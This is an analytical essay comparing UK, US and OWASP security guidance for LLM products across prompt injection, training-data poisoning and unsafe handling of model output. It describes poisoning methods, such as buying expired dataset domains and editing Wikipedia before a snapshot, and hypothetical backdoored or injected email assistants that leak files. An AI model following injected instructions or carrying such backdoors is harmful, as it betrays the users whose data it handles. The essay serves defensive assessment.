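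- In split-view poisoning, the attacker exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses and not copies of the pages. Some of the domains have expired. The attacker buys them and puts new content at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. The agencies put the price of enough domains at roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for one of them.
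- In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before its scheduled snapshot. Volunteers may reverse the edit within hours, but the snapshot has already preserved it. The agencies cite an analysis in which attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Hashes work well against the first attack. The dataset's curator publishes a hash of each page as it originally stood, and the developer discards any page that no longer matches its hash. The agencies suggest that sites counter the second attack by taking snapshots in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Data that a developer crawls directly from the web has no trusted original to compare with, so the agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many separate sites. They advise organisations that can't vet such data not to use it yet.

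The agencies also say that organisations "should strongly consider" requiring suppliers to provide a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". Because the certificate covers only known problems, a developer can truthfully certify a model that contains a backdoor nobody has found. The agencies call filtering of training data "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. Ideally, they say, the developer of a large general-purpose model would attest to its filtering methods and supply test results.

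Their advice on telling poisoning from drift is less convincing. They suggest that slow changes in performance point to drift and abrupt ones to an attack. The fine-tuned email assistant from the first section would show neither, because its accuracy stays the same until a particular supplier's name appears, and one approved invoice barely changes the average.

### Model outputs

The documents are least demanding on improper output handling. Of the 72 provisions, the closest is that developers "should evaluate model outputs" to ensure that they don't give system operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". This is a recommendation, and it addresses the wrong attacker in the email case, where neither the customer nor the employee did anything hostile. Evaluating outputs is also different from handling them safely. A tester may read a thousand harmless replies, and the program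 that displays them would still run a script contained in the next one.

Nobody explicitly tells producers to convert markup into plain characters before showing a model's reply in a browser. The UK government may have deliberately left this to its Software Code of Practice, which it expects producers to read together with the Code, since the flaw is an ordinary software one. The Code does say that organisations "shall provide" developers with training in secure coding for AI. The Guidelines from the NCSC and its partners come closer to an explicit requirement. They ask producers to write every part of an AI system with practices that reduce or eliminate known classes of vulnerability "where plausible", and using a web framework that neutralises markup by default would count. They also ask for "effective guardrails around model outputs", but only "if necessary".

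The NSA and its partners want organisations to monitor outputs to check that the model performs as expected, and to collect examples of biased outputs so that they can correct the bias. They also say that organisations should generally classify a model's output at the same level as its input data. A summary of a confidential file would then be confidential too, and software that blocks such material from leaving the company could also block the summary. Classifying outputs this way does not address the risk that a reply contains a script.

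### Who has to act

The Code and the standard assign duties by role, and one company can have several roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed or deploy one, either for themselves or for others under contract. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the model or system.

In the email example, the company that trained the language model and the producer that built the assistant on top of it are both developers. If the producer also hosts the assistant and connects it to each customer's mail, it is a system operator too. The customer is probably also a system operator, because it deploys the assistant within its own infrastructure, and it is a data custodian for its mail and files. A reseller that neither develops nor deploys the product is probably outside the Code.

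The developer is responsible for documenting training data, releasing hashes and supplying updates. The system operator is responsible for logging actions, tailoring disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and telling end-users about limitations. They share other duties, such as creating and testing plans for incidents and recovery. They also share the two duties that matter most for prompt injection, withstanding attacks and limiting permissions, so each could blame the other after a break-in.

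One provision covers threats that the developer can't resolve. The developer "shall" communicate such a threat to system operators, who "shall communicate this information to End-users". The message "should" describe the risk and recommend what to do about it. The assistant's producer could comply by warning its customers that hostile emails may influence the assistant, and the customers could comply by passing the warning on to their staff.

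The NCSC and its partners had put more weight on the producer in 2023. They reasoned that users, including companies that build on somebody else's model, usually lack the visibility or expertise to assess the risks of an AI component. Providers should therefore "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". They may limit themselves to informing and advising users only where they can't mitigate a risk.

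The Frontier Model Forum prefers to call agent security "a shared responsibility" among several parties, including developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services that agents visit, and users. Developers have "ongoing work to do" against prompt injection and memory poisoning. Deployers "can draw on" established controls such as isolating the agent, limiting its privileges, and validating inputs and outputs. Users choose what to use the agent for and what access to give it, and the Forum says the potential damage grows directly with the trust and permissions they grant. The brief is an overview, not a code, so it doesn't use the word "shall". Its categories also overlap. The email assistant's producer is a developer because it built the agent and a deployer because it serves the agent to users.

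### Whether shared duties return the burden to customers

The obvious objection is that this undoes secure by design. In 2023, CISA and its partners set out to move the burden of security from customers to producers. If a producer can meet part of its duty by warning that emails may contain hostile instructions, and leave the customer to work out what to do, the burden returns to the customer. The warning looks much like the hardening guides the agencies criticised. Under the UK Code, system operators choose their controls in light of cost and their own risk tolerance, so the customer pays for them too. The Forum also speaks for the companies whose burden would become lighter.

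The reply is that only the deployer knows what the product can reach. Suppose a producer sells the same assistant to a school and a law firm. The school lets it search a folder of timetables, and the firm lets it search every client's file. A hostile email that would be a nuisance at the school could be a disaster at the firm. The Forum makes this argument by comparing an agent in a tight sandbox with one that has broad access to files and stored credentials. One precaution it discusses for riskier uses is never to let an agent have private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders all at once. Whether an assistant has all three can depend on what the customer connects to it.

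The reply is right about who has the knowledge, but the customer can act on it only if the producer has built the means. The law firm can't restrict the search to one client's folder if the assistant has no such setting. Under secure by design, the producer should therefore build the limits, ship the product with the narrow ones switched on and show each customer what the assistant can reach. The customer should then decide whether to widen them. The NCSC and its partners recommend nearly the same thing, that the safest setting should be the default or, ideally, the only option. A producer that ships full access with a warning has not done its share, even though it may have met the provision on communicating threats.

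Asking an employee to approve each risky action also shifts work to the customer. The Forum concedes that users may approve such requests without checking them, and that this may create an "illusion of oversight".

The reply doesn't work at all for poisoning, because the customer knows least about the training data. The law firm can't inspect the emails on which the producer fine-tuned its model. It can ask for the certificate that the NSA and its partners recommend, but a small firm has little power to insist on one. The reply also doesn't work for the display of model outputs in a browser, since the producer wrote that code and can correct it for every customer. The case for sharing duties is therefore strongest only for prompt injection and the access that makes an injection harmful.

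The table below gives each document's closest advice on each attack, with "shall" and "should" where the document uses them as defined terms.

| Document | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2023 (NCSC) | Named as an example; check inputs, restrict actions, log prompts | Treat outside models as untrusted code; document data sources; share hashes | Use guardrails "if necessary"; restrict what the model can trigger |
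| Code of Practice, 2025 (UK government), and EN 304 223, 2025 (ETSI) | Named only in the introduction; *shall* withstand adversarial attacks; *shall* limit permissions | *Shall* document public training data; *shall* release hashes; *should* record source and date | *Should* evaluate outputs for unintended influence by operators or end-users |
| *AI Data Security*, 2025 (NSA) | Not one of its three risk areas | Trace, hash and sign data; seek certificates from suppliers; filter as a best effort | Monitor outputs; classify them at the same level as inputs |
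| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026 (as Edwards reports it) | Risks inherited from language models; privilege risks; deploy in increments | Manage third-party components | Monitor agents and keep human oversight |
| Sheet on MCP, 2026 (as Jamison reports it) | Validate inputs; examine trust between connected services | None in Jamison's account | Address risks from tools that the system calls as it runs |

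## The risk lists used as a yardstick

None of the 72 provisions in the UK Code mentions prompt injection, and a reader would notice the gap only by comparing the Code with a separate list of attacks. Risk lists can be used for this comparison, though their compilers meant them mainly to help set priorities. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, security teams also use such lists to test products, choose controls and document risks for auditors and boards.

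### How volunteers made the OWASP list

In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson, now an executive at the security company Exabeam, looked for research on LLM vulnerabilities. He recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that he found plenty on AI in general but little organised work on LLMs. He collected papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT, then gave it some entries from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and asked for a draft in the same format. He thought the result looked interesting and sent it to Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates version 0.5 of the LLM list to May 2023 and version 1.1 to October.

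OWASP now runs a volunteer workstream for each entry on the list, and hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most. Before 2026 the ranking depended entirely on their judgement. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. At the time, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid if they took enough care. He now thinks prompt injection is unavoidable.

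### The three attacks in three editions

The number in an entry's label is its rank. The table combines the 2023 order from Cyber Compliance Watch, the 2025 order from OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*, and the 2026 order from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP released the 2025 edition in November 2024 and the 2026 edition in August 2026.

| Attack | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
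|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01, Prompt Injection (1st) | LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection (1st) | LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection (1st) |
| Poisoning | LLM03, Training Data Poisoning (3rd) | LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning (4th) | LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning (5th) |
| Unsafe use of outputs | LLM02, Insecure Output Handling (2nd) | LLM05:2025, Improper Output Handling (5th) | LLM10:2026, Improper Output Handling (10th) |

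An entry can fall because others rise, so output handling's drop in the table doesn't mean it has almost stopped mattering. Poisoning lost a place in 2026 when excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI product more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, climbed from sixth to third. Output handling fell five places because all five entries below it in 2025 overtook it. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entries above output handling had become more urgent and that it had not become safe.

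OWASP also widened some entries, including the one that fell furthest in 2026. Invicti reports that improper output handling now includes terminals that obey control codes in a model's reply, and programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in the reply. The contractor's attack in the first section relied on such fetching. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio.

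The labels can also mislead. LLM05 is improper output handling in the 2025 edition and data and model poisoning in the 2026 edition, so a producer that says it has "addressed LLM05" could mean either. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese technology site, Eric (2026) found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August. The 2026 edition had by then been on OWASP's resources page for more than a week.

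### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared the vote with records of what had gone wrong. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It then built classifiers to assign each record to a risk, and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one-quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as wanting to prevent "one noisy year of data" from overturning practitioners' judgement.

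An invented example shows the effect of this weighting. Suppose each entry gets a score $V$ from the vote and a score $I$ from the incidents, both between 0 and 100, and that its combined score is

$$S = 0.75V + 0.25I.$$

| Entry | Vote $V$ | Incidents $I$ | Combined $S$ | Rank by vote | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90 | 10 | 70.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoning | 60 | 20 | 50.0 | 2 | 3 |
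| Output handling | 50 | 30 | 45.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 90 | 52.5 | 4 | 2 |

Misinformation, which is false or misleading output that a person or program relies on, comes last in the vote but moves up to second because it has many incidents. Poisoning and output handling each drop a place, although their own scores are unchanged. Prompt injection still comes first despite having the fewest incidents.

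With these weights, an entry overtakes another if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in the vote. Misinformation overtakes poisoning because it is 20 points behind in the vote and 70 ahead in incidents. It can't overtake prompt injection, because it is 50 points behind in the vote and would need an incident lead of more than 150 on a scale of 100. An entry that leads another by more than a third of the scale in the vote stays ahead whatever their incident scores. OWASP's actual scores may work differently, but the project leads describe the same kind of result, in which incident data can move an entry by a tier where the gap is wide but can't reorder the whole list.

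### Why prompt injection stayed first

Infosecurity Magazine, citing the OWASP document, reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote, and it rose two places to seventh. Both measures supported keeping sensitive information disclosure second and moving excessive agency up.

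OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": security teams work hard to block the attack, so fewer successful cases reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

This explanation is probably partly true, but it is hard to test because it treats a low count as a sign of good defences, so no count could lower the attack's rank. Better evidence would be a comparison of similar products with and without defences, or a count of blocked attempts. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the defences that keep the count low must mostly be outside the model, such as limits on what it can access.

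The count could also be low for reasons unrelated to defence. Many incidents never reach a public database. Some flaws in hosted products need no CVE record, and Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, pointed out that CVE isn't guaranteed to include even all publicly disclosed flaws. Victims may also not notice an attack, because a file search triggered by prompt injection can look like the employee's own in the access log.

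This second problem probably affects poisoning more, because someone has to discover a backdoor before anyone can report it. When a chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, the customer sees it, which may partly explain why misinformation was so prominent in the incident data.

The sorting adds further uncertainty. OWASP couldn't classify 1,075 records, or 14% of the total. The other 6,639 average about 664 for each of the ten entries, so the incident order could change considerably if many of the unclassified records belonged to one attack. Automatic classification can also go wrong. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses LLMs to sort incident reports, and *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot to test whether models could classify as consistently as people. The pilot compared eight models with expert reviewers, who read only 10 incidents.

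OWASP's incident total combines records from vulnerability databases, which include flaws that researchers found before anyone exploited them, with records from harm databases, which cover events that hurt somebody. Patel describes the incident data as showing what has caused real-world harm, but that can't be true of every record.

### Causes and effects in the same ranking

The entries overlap, and this may explain some of the disagreement between votes and incidents. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 document arranges them as a target with three rings:

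- The outer ring holds the entry points, which are prompt injection, supply chain flaws, and data and model poisoning.
- The middle ring holds weaknesses that amplify an attack. These are excessive agency, improper output handling, weaknesses in embeddings, and exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt.
- The centre holds the impacts: disclosure of sensitive information, misinformation, and unbounded consumption, which means running up excessive computing costs.

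The contractor's attack passes through every ring, from poisoning and prompt injection through improper output handling to the disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier that gives each incident a single label has to pick one of these. An investigator who knows only that a file leaked would probably choose disclosure. Over thousands of records, that choice would raise disclosure in the ranking and lower prompt injection, even if most of the leaks began with an injection.

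A page planted by an attacker is hard to classify. OWASP's 2025 description of poisoning includes embedding data, but SC Media reports that the 2026 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers attackers who poison search results. If the page contains false bank details and an employee pays the wrong account, someone could also classify the event as misinformation. Two careful people could therefore rank the risks differently using the same incidents.

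Ranking causes and effects together doesn't make much sense when one leads to the other. Icy roads and broken legs both belong in advice to pedestrians, for example, but it would be odd to ask which is the bigger risk.

### Lists that count other things

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use. It has no ranking, but groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting initial access or taking data out. Its case studies show how techniques have followed one another in practice. An analyst would record the contractor's attack as a sequence of techniques. Displaying markup unchecked is the producer's mistake, not an attacker's technique, so the analyst would record how the attacker used the reply to get data out. For the mistake itself, the analyst would use MITRE's CWE catalogue.

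*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on predictive systems, such as spam filters, from attacks on generative ones, such as LLMs. It then sorts them by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows and can control. It places poisoning in the training stage and indirect prompt injection after release. Indirect prompt injection requires control of something the model will read, such as an email. Because the taxonomy covers attacks on machine-learning systems, it has no class for improper output handling, which is a fault in the ordinary code around the model. NIST's taxonomy is more useful than a top ten for defining terms, but producers can't use it to decide where to start.

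OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a collection of threats with matching controls. *Input threats*, one of its chapters, covers prompt injection and other attacks on deployed systems. It explains how to implement each control, how much the control reduces the risk, where it falls short and which standards already cover it. One control is to limit how often each user can query the model, which slows attackers who need many attempts to find a text that works. OWASP notes that this may not help when the attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere, or on a similar one.

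Another control is logging, on which the Exchange is far more specific than CISA's pledge. It recommends recording which retrieved passages entered the model's context, so that an investigator can trace an indirect injection to a particular document and the person who put it there. With those records, the company in the earlier example could identify the contractor's page. The Exchange also compares the control with ISO 27002, an international information security standard, and concludes that the standard's logging and monitoring provisions cover the control but give no details on patterns of AI attacks.

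OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. It ranks the risks of AI systems that act on their own, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents. Memory and context poisoning is entry ASI06, which would cover an email assistant that remembers a planted instruction from one week to the next.

The leads of the LLM list say that it covers models as components of an application. Help Net Security reports that the risk moves to the agentic list once a model has tools it can call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. The boundary is less clear in practice, because even an assistant that only summarises mail calls a file search, and the LLM list still ranks excessive agency third. Invicti reports that OWASP considers the two lists complementary and that neither covers everything alone.

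### What ten ranked entries can and cannot do

The best argument for a short list is that people use it. OWASP (2026) counted 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours. A small company without AI specialists can read ten headings in a few minutes and realize that it has never considered where its training data came from. A customer can ask a supplier how it handles LLM01:2026, and both can look up the same definition. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten entries to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and the CWE, so a company that already uses one of those can find the corresponding entries.

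Adding incident data also made the list more credible, despite the problems with the count. Without it, voters would have had no sign that they might be underrating misinformation. The project leads published the disagreements instead of hiding them in an average, so outsiders can dispute the result.

The limit of ten entries is arbitrary. The eleventh risk gets no entry, even if it is almost as serious as the tenth, and the compilers have to broaden entries to stay within the limit. The 2023 edition had a separate entry for model theft. In 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, copying a model is one of several harms under unbounded consumption, where a reader looking for theft might not think to check.

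Many of the people involved also work for companies that sell security products. Wilson is at Exabeam, and Michael Bargury, one of the workstream leads, is chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. In OWASP's announcement, Bargury welcomes excessive agency's third-place ranking as a guide to where companies should start. The incident data support him on that entry, so his endorsement is not evidence that the ranking is skewed. Still, three-quarters of the result comes from a vote, and voters may well worry most about the problems they work on every day.

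The ranking is also a weak guide to the risks of any particular product. Suppose the email assistant's producer buys a finished model, does no fine-tuning, and gives the assistant access to one harmless folder. Its web page, however, displays replies without neutralising markup. An injection could expose little of value from the folder, but a script in a reply would run with the access of the employee's session. For this producer, the tenth entry is more urgent than the fifth, and perhaps more urgent than the first. If the producer worked through the list from the top, it would reach the browser flaw last, although that flaw is probably the easiest to fix.

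## How a commitment is checked against a risk list

The entries in a ranked risk list work as a checklist, even though the ranking may be a poor guide to what a particular producer should fix first. To find out what a pledge or code covers, an analyst can make a table, called a crosswalk, with the provisions down one side and the attacks along the top, then look for gaps. An analyst can make a crosswalk quickly but can also easily get it wrong.

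### Building a crosswalk

The work has five steps.

1. Fix the edition of the risk list and write the year into every label, as in LLM01:2026.
2. Split the commitment into single provisions. Even the 72 provisions of the UK government's Code need more splitting in places. In 3.1, analysing threats is a duty but covering poisoning is only a recommendation, and an analyst who treats the two as one turns a recommendation into a duty.
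3. Match each provision with every entry it bears on, then read the table the other way, from each attack to the provisions, to find the gaps. A provision with no match may still be worth having. A ban on default passwords is useful although the LLM list has no entry for them.
4. Grade each match. "Named" means that the drafters mention the attack. "Implied" means that they don't, but that following the provision would normally prevent the attack, limit its damage or help someone discover it. "Silent" covers everything else.
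5. Ask whether anyone could test the provision. Two competent testers with the same product should reach the same answer.

Most disagreements will be about "implied". Multi-factor authentication does nothing about a stranger's email, because the stranger never logs in. But it might stop a thief with a stolen password from planting a false page in the company's files, so a generous analyst could say that it covers poisoning. By that reasoning, almost any security measure would cover almost any attack. The word "normally" in the definition is meant to exclude such cases, but it leaves room for argument.

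Damianakis and Psounis used a similar three-level grade to compare 44 published schemes for classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks with their own taxonomy, PIAtlas. They recorded whether a scheme's category names a type of attack, includes it only in examples or as one option among several, or omits it. Of the 1,488 categories they extracted, 779 matched at least one of their types. The other 709 describe something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text arrives. Two documents can divide up the subject differently, so an empty box is not necessarily an omission.

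### Published crosswalks

RAND, a US research organisation, provides an AI security tool organised by control. For each control, the tool gives the action to take, the threats it mitigates and a one-sentence reason. The threats come from three OWASP lists, on LLMs, machine learning and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), and from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group.

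RAND lists 23 controls for companies that build a model into internal products. It matches five to prompt injection, four to insecure output handling and one to training data poisoning. The poisoning control is to document and review every change to training datasets, model code and configurations.

Readers can use the reasons to judge the matches, which vary in quality. For models in external products, RAND recommends specifying output formats and validating the output with deterministic code, which gives the same result every time. It matches this control with insecure output handling, and the match is good. RAND also recommends defining the model's role and having it ignore attempts to modify its core instructions. It matches this control with prompt injection because it "ensures that the model adheres strictly to predefined roles and limitations". That claims too much, because a line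 in the system prompt telling the email assistant to ignore other people's instructions is just more text in the same context as the stranger's email.

RAND advises companies to restrict an LLM's access to networks, internal services and APIs. It lists excessive agency and insecure plugin design among the threats this mitigates, but omits prompt injection, which would be a useful match. A producer who looked up only prompt injection would find filters, monitoring and a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws), but not the control that limits what the assistant can do after an injection succeeds.

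Some of the matches also differ between internal and external products. RAND describes the monitoring of model interactions in the same words for both, but matches it with insecure output handling only for internal products. It matches semantic filters with insecure output handling only for external products. There may be a good reason for these differences, but RAND's one-sentence explanations don't include it.

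Other published crosswalks are coarser. The UK government cites OWASP at the start of ten of its 13 principles but doesn't name a particular entry, so a reader can't tell which attack the drafters had in mind. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the institute has mapped its European standard to the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Cyber Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines. Such mappings save a company from repeating the same paperwork for each of the four. They are less useful for finding gaps, because two sets of requirements can match perfectly and omit the same attack.

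### When the numbers change

RAND puts a year on its API labels, such as API8:2023, but not on its LLM labels. The names beside the LLM labels show that the labels come from OWASP's 2023 edition. If someone copies only the labels into a spreadsheet, readers can't tell which edition is meant, and the same labels have different meanings in later editions.

| Label | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
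|---|---|---|---|
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

RAND matches LLM05 with scans of containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs to run. This made sense in 2023, when LLM05 referred to supply-chain risks, because a scan can find a compromised component from a supplier. But a reader using the 2025 list would conclude that the scan deals with improper output handling, and a reader using the 2026 list would conclude that it deals with poisoning. The email assistant's producer could then record both attacks as addressed without having checked any replies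 or training examples.

A spot check of the best-known entry, prompt injection, would not reveal the error, because that entry has been LLM01 in every edition. Translating the labels by name is better but not enough, because OWASP has also changed what some entries cover. A control that an analyst matched with "training data poisoning" in 2023 may not protect the stored retrieval data that OWASP later added, so each match needs to be rechecked.

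### The pledge and the Code against three attacks

The two tables below apply the method to CISA's pledge and the UK Code, using the 2026 edition of the OWASP list. The columns cover LLM01:2026 (prompt injection), LLM05:2026 (data and model poisoning) and LLM10:2026 (improper output handling). The grades are original to this comparison, and neither CISA nor the UK government has endorsed them. The tables include reasons so that readers can dispute the grades.

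For the pledge, only the goals count. CISA also suggests ways of meeting them, but a signatory doesn't promise to use any of those.

| Pledge goal | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Output handling | Reason for the grades | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Silent | Silent | Silent | The attacker doesn't normally need the user's password | Yes, by opening an account |
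| Default passwords | Silent | Silent | Silent | As above | Yes, by installing the product |
| Vulnerability classes | Implied, if chosen | Implied in part, if chosen | Implied, if chosen | The producer picks the class; cross-site scripting would cover one form of unsafe output, and unsafe loading of model files one form of poisoning | Only if the producer publishes a measure |
| Security patches | Implied | Implied | Implied | Quick delivery of any fix shortens the time attackers have | Yes for installed software; hardly for a hosted product |
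| Disclosure policy | Implied | Implied | Implied | Outsiders may test the product, including its AI features, and report flaws | Yes, by reading the policy |
| CVE records | Implied | Implied | Implied | Serious flaws of any kind can need a record, though no CWE entry describes poisoned training data | Partly: published records are visible, missing ones are not |
| Evidence of intrusions | Implied | Implied | Implied | Logs can show what an injected assistant opened, who edited a page or what a hijacked session did | Yes, by staging an event and looking for it in the logs |

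For the Code, the table lists the ten provisions most directly relevant to the attacks. It leaves out the duties on disclosure policies and updates, which would get the same grades as the matching goals in the pledge.

| Provision of the Code | Prompt injection | Poisoning | Output handling | Reason for the grades | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2: *shall* withstand adversarial attacks | Implied | Implied | Silent | A hostile email fits the glossary's definition of an adversarial attack, and the glossary calls poisoning a type of adversarial attack; unsafe display is a fault outside the model | No, there is no pass mark |
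| 2.6: *shall* limit permissions | Implied | Implied | Implied | An injected or backdoored model can do less, and so can a database command it writes; a script in a browser is unaffected | Yes, by comparing permissions with functions |
| 3.1: *shall* analyse threats | Implied | Named (*should*) | Implied | The duty is general; only the recommendation lists attacks | Only that an analysis exists |
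| 5.4.1: *shall* check and sanitise data and inputs at the design stage | Implied, doubtfully | Implied | Silent | The duty covers training data but may not reach emails that arrive after launch | Only that some check exists |
| 6.2: *shall* mitigate attacks through an API | Implied | Named (in an example) | Silent | Limits on the rate of queries slow repeated attempts; the example mentions attackers who poison a model | Yes, for a rate limit |
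| 8.1.2: *shall* release hashes | Silent | Implied | Silent | A hash exposes a swapped model file | Yes |
| 8.2: *shall* document public training data | Silent | Named | Silent | The drafters give poisoning as the reason for the duty | Yes, with access to the records |
| 9.1: *shall* test before release | Implied | Implied | Implied | A security assessment could include any of the attacks | Only that a test took place |
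| 9.4.1: *should* evaluate outputs for unintended influence | Implied | Silent | Implied | The provision concerns users and operators who steer the system | No |
| 12.2: *should* analyse logs | Implied | Named (*should*) | Implied | The drafters mention poisoning, and also security breaches in general | Only that someone analyses them |

CISA names none of the attacks in the pledge, yet 15 of the 21 boxes are marked "implied". The coverage is weaker than that count suggests. Twelve of the 15 concern what the producer does about a flaw that already exists: delivering a fix, accepting a report, publishing a record or keeping a log. The other three, all in the vulnerability-class row, depend on a choice the producer may never make.

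In the Code, poisoning gets four "named" grades and the other two attacks get none. The Code mentions poisoning in five of its 72 provisions, but one of them, 8.2.1 on what training data records should include, repeats the mention in 8.2. Treating the two as separate rows would add a "named" grade without adding any protection, which is one weakness of counting.

The grades can be turned into a score that measures how often the drafters wrote about an attack, but not how well the provisions protect against it. With two points for "named" and one for "implied", the ten provisions score 13 for poisoning, 8 for prompt injection and 5 for output handling. But a producer who fully met the duty on permissions would probably do more against prompt injection than one who met all four provisions that name poisoning would do against poisoning.

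### What a match cannot prove

A provision can mention an attack without requiring anything that stops it. Provision 8.2 gets the highest grade for poisoning, but a developer can keep every record it requires and still train a backdoor into the model.

A provision can also be graded too low. Provision 2.6, on permissions, mentions no attack, so it never gets more than "implied". A rival code containing only the line "developers shall consider prompt injection" would get a higher grade. Yet an assistant that has no permission to send mail can't send a confidential file to a stranger, whatever instructions the stranger's email contains.

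A crosswalk also compares only two documents, so finding out what the product does requires a test. CISA states that it does not enforce or verify adherence to the pledge, so even a perfect match would show only what a signatory said it would try to do.

### Turning an entry into a test

Improper output handling is the easiest of the three to test. The tester replaces the language model with a program that always returns the same reply, containing a harmless script that displays a message. If the message appears in the employee's browser, the product has failed. Because the reply is fixed, the result is the same every time. The tester can repeat the test for each place the output goes, using a database command for the database and a shell command for the shell.

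Prompt injection needs statistics, because a model can respond differently to the same email on different runs. The tester has to decide what counts as a failure (the assistant puts text from a confidential file into its reply, say), write a set of hostile emails and run each one several times. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Even a rate of zero says less than it seems to. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest $p$ that the result leaves plausible:

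$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Even if 300 test attempts all fail, $p$ could still be about 1%. An attacker who sent 500 such emails would then have a chance of $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or more than 99%, of succeeding at least once. The real risk is higher, because an attacker looks for the text that works best.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, also warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, so they suggest averaging over repeated sessions. They also warn that the attacks have to suit the product. A banking chatbot that resists questions about chemistry may still comply with a fraudulent request about an account, so comparing two different products by their rates alone can mislead. An auditor who receives a rate therefore also needs to know which attacks were used,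 how many runs were made and which version of the product was tested.

Poisoning is the hardest of these risks to test from outside. Checking a model file against its published hash takes seconds, but a product with a backdoor will seem normal to a tester who never types the trigger.

### Verification standards and conformity assessment

Writing such tests from scratch for every product is slow, and two testers may choose different ones. A verification standard gives them a common set of requirements. OWASP has a project to provide one, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), modelled on its older standard for ordinary applications. Its requirements are statements for a tester to verify. One in that style might be "verify that the application encodes model output before putting it in a web page", which is much easier to check than a heading like "improper output handling". A verification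 standard is therefore better suited to a crosswalk than a top ten, though passing proves only that the product meets the written requirements, which may be incomplete.

ETSI has planned something similar for its European standard, EN 304 223. The standard refers readers to TS 104 216, a specification for evaluating AI systems against the standard's provisions. However, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from the UK technology trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development. ETSI didn't mention the specification in May 2026, when it described the standard, the implementation guide and the mappings to other frameworks, so its publication is unconfirmed. Like the standard's other references, TS 104 216 is optional.

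The assessment method will matter a great deal for a duty like "withstand adversarial attacks". Someone has to decide which attacks the assessor tries, how many times, and how many may succeed.

ETSI has published a method for a related problem, which is that an AI product can change after its assessment when the producer retrains the model or the data drifts. Because a one-off audit is no longer enough, TS 104 008 (ETSI, 2026) sets out an automated, continuing assessment that turns high-level requirements into measurable quantities and keeps checking them. This would suit the email assistant, whose producer might replace the model every few months. But TS 104 008 covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and running a weak test more often doesn't make it more rigorous.

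### Outside red teams

A red team attacks a product as a real attacker would, but with the owner's permission. The UK government requires developers to test their products before release, but only recommends that they use independent testers and share the findings with system operators. The email assistant's producer could therefore do its own testing, keep the results private and still meet every testing requirement.

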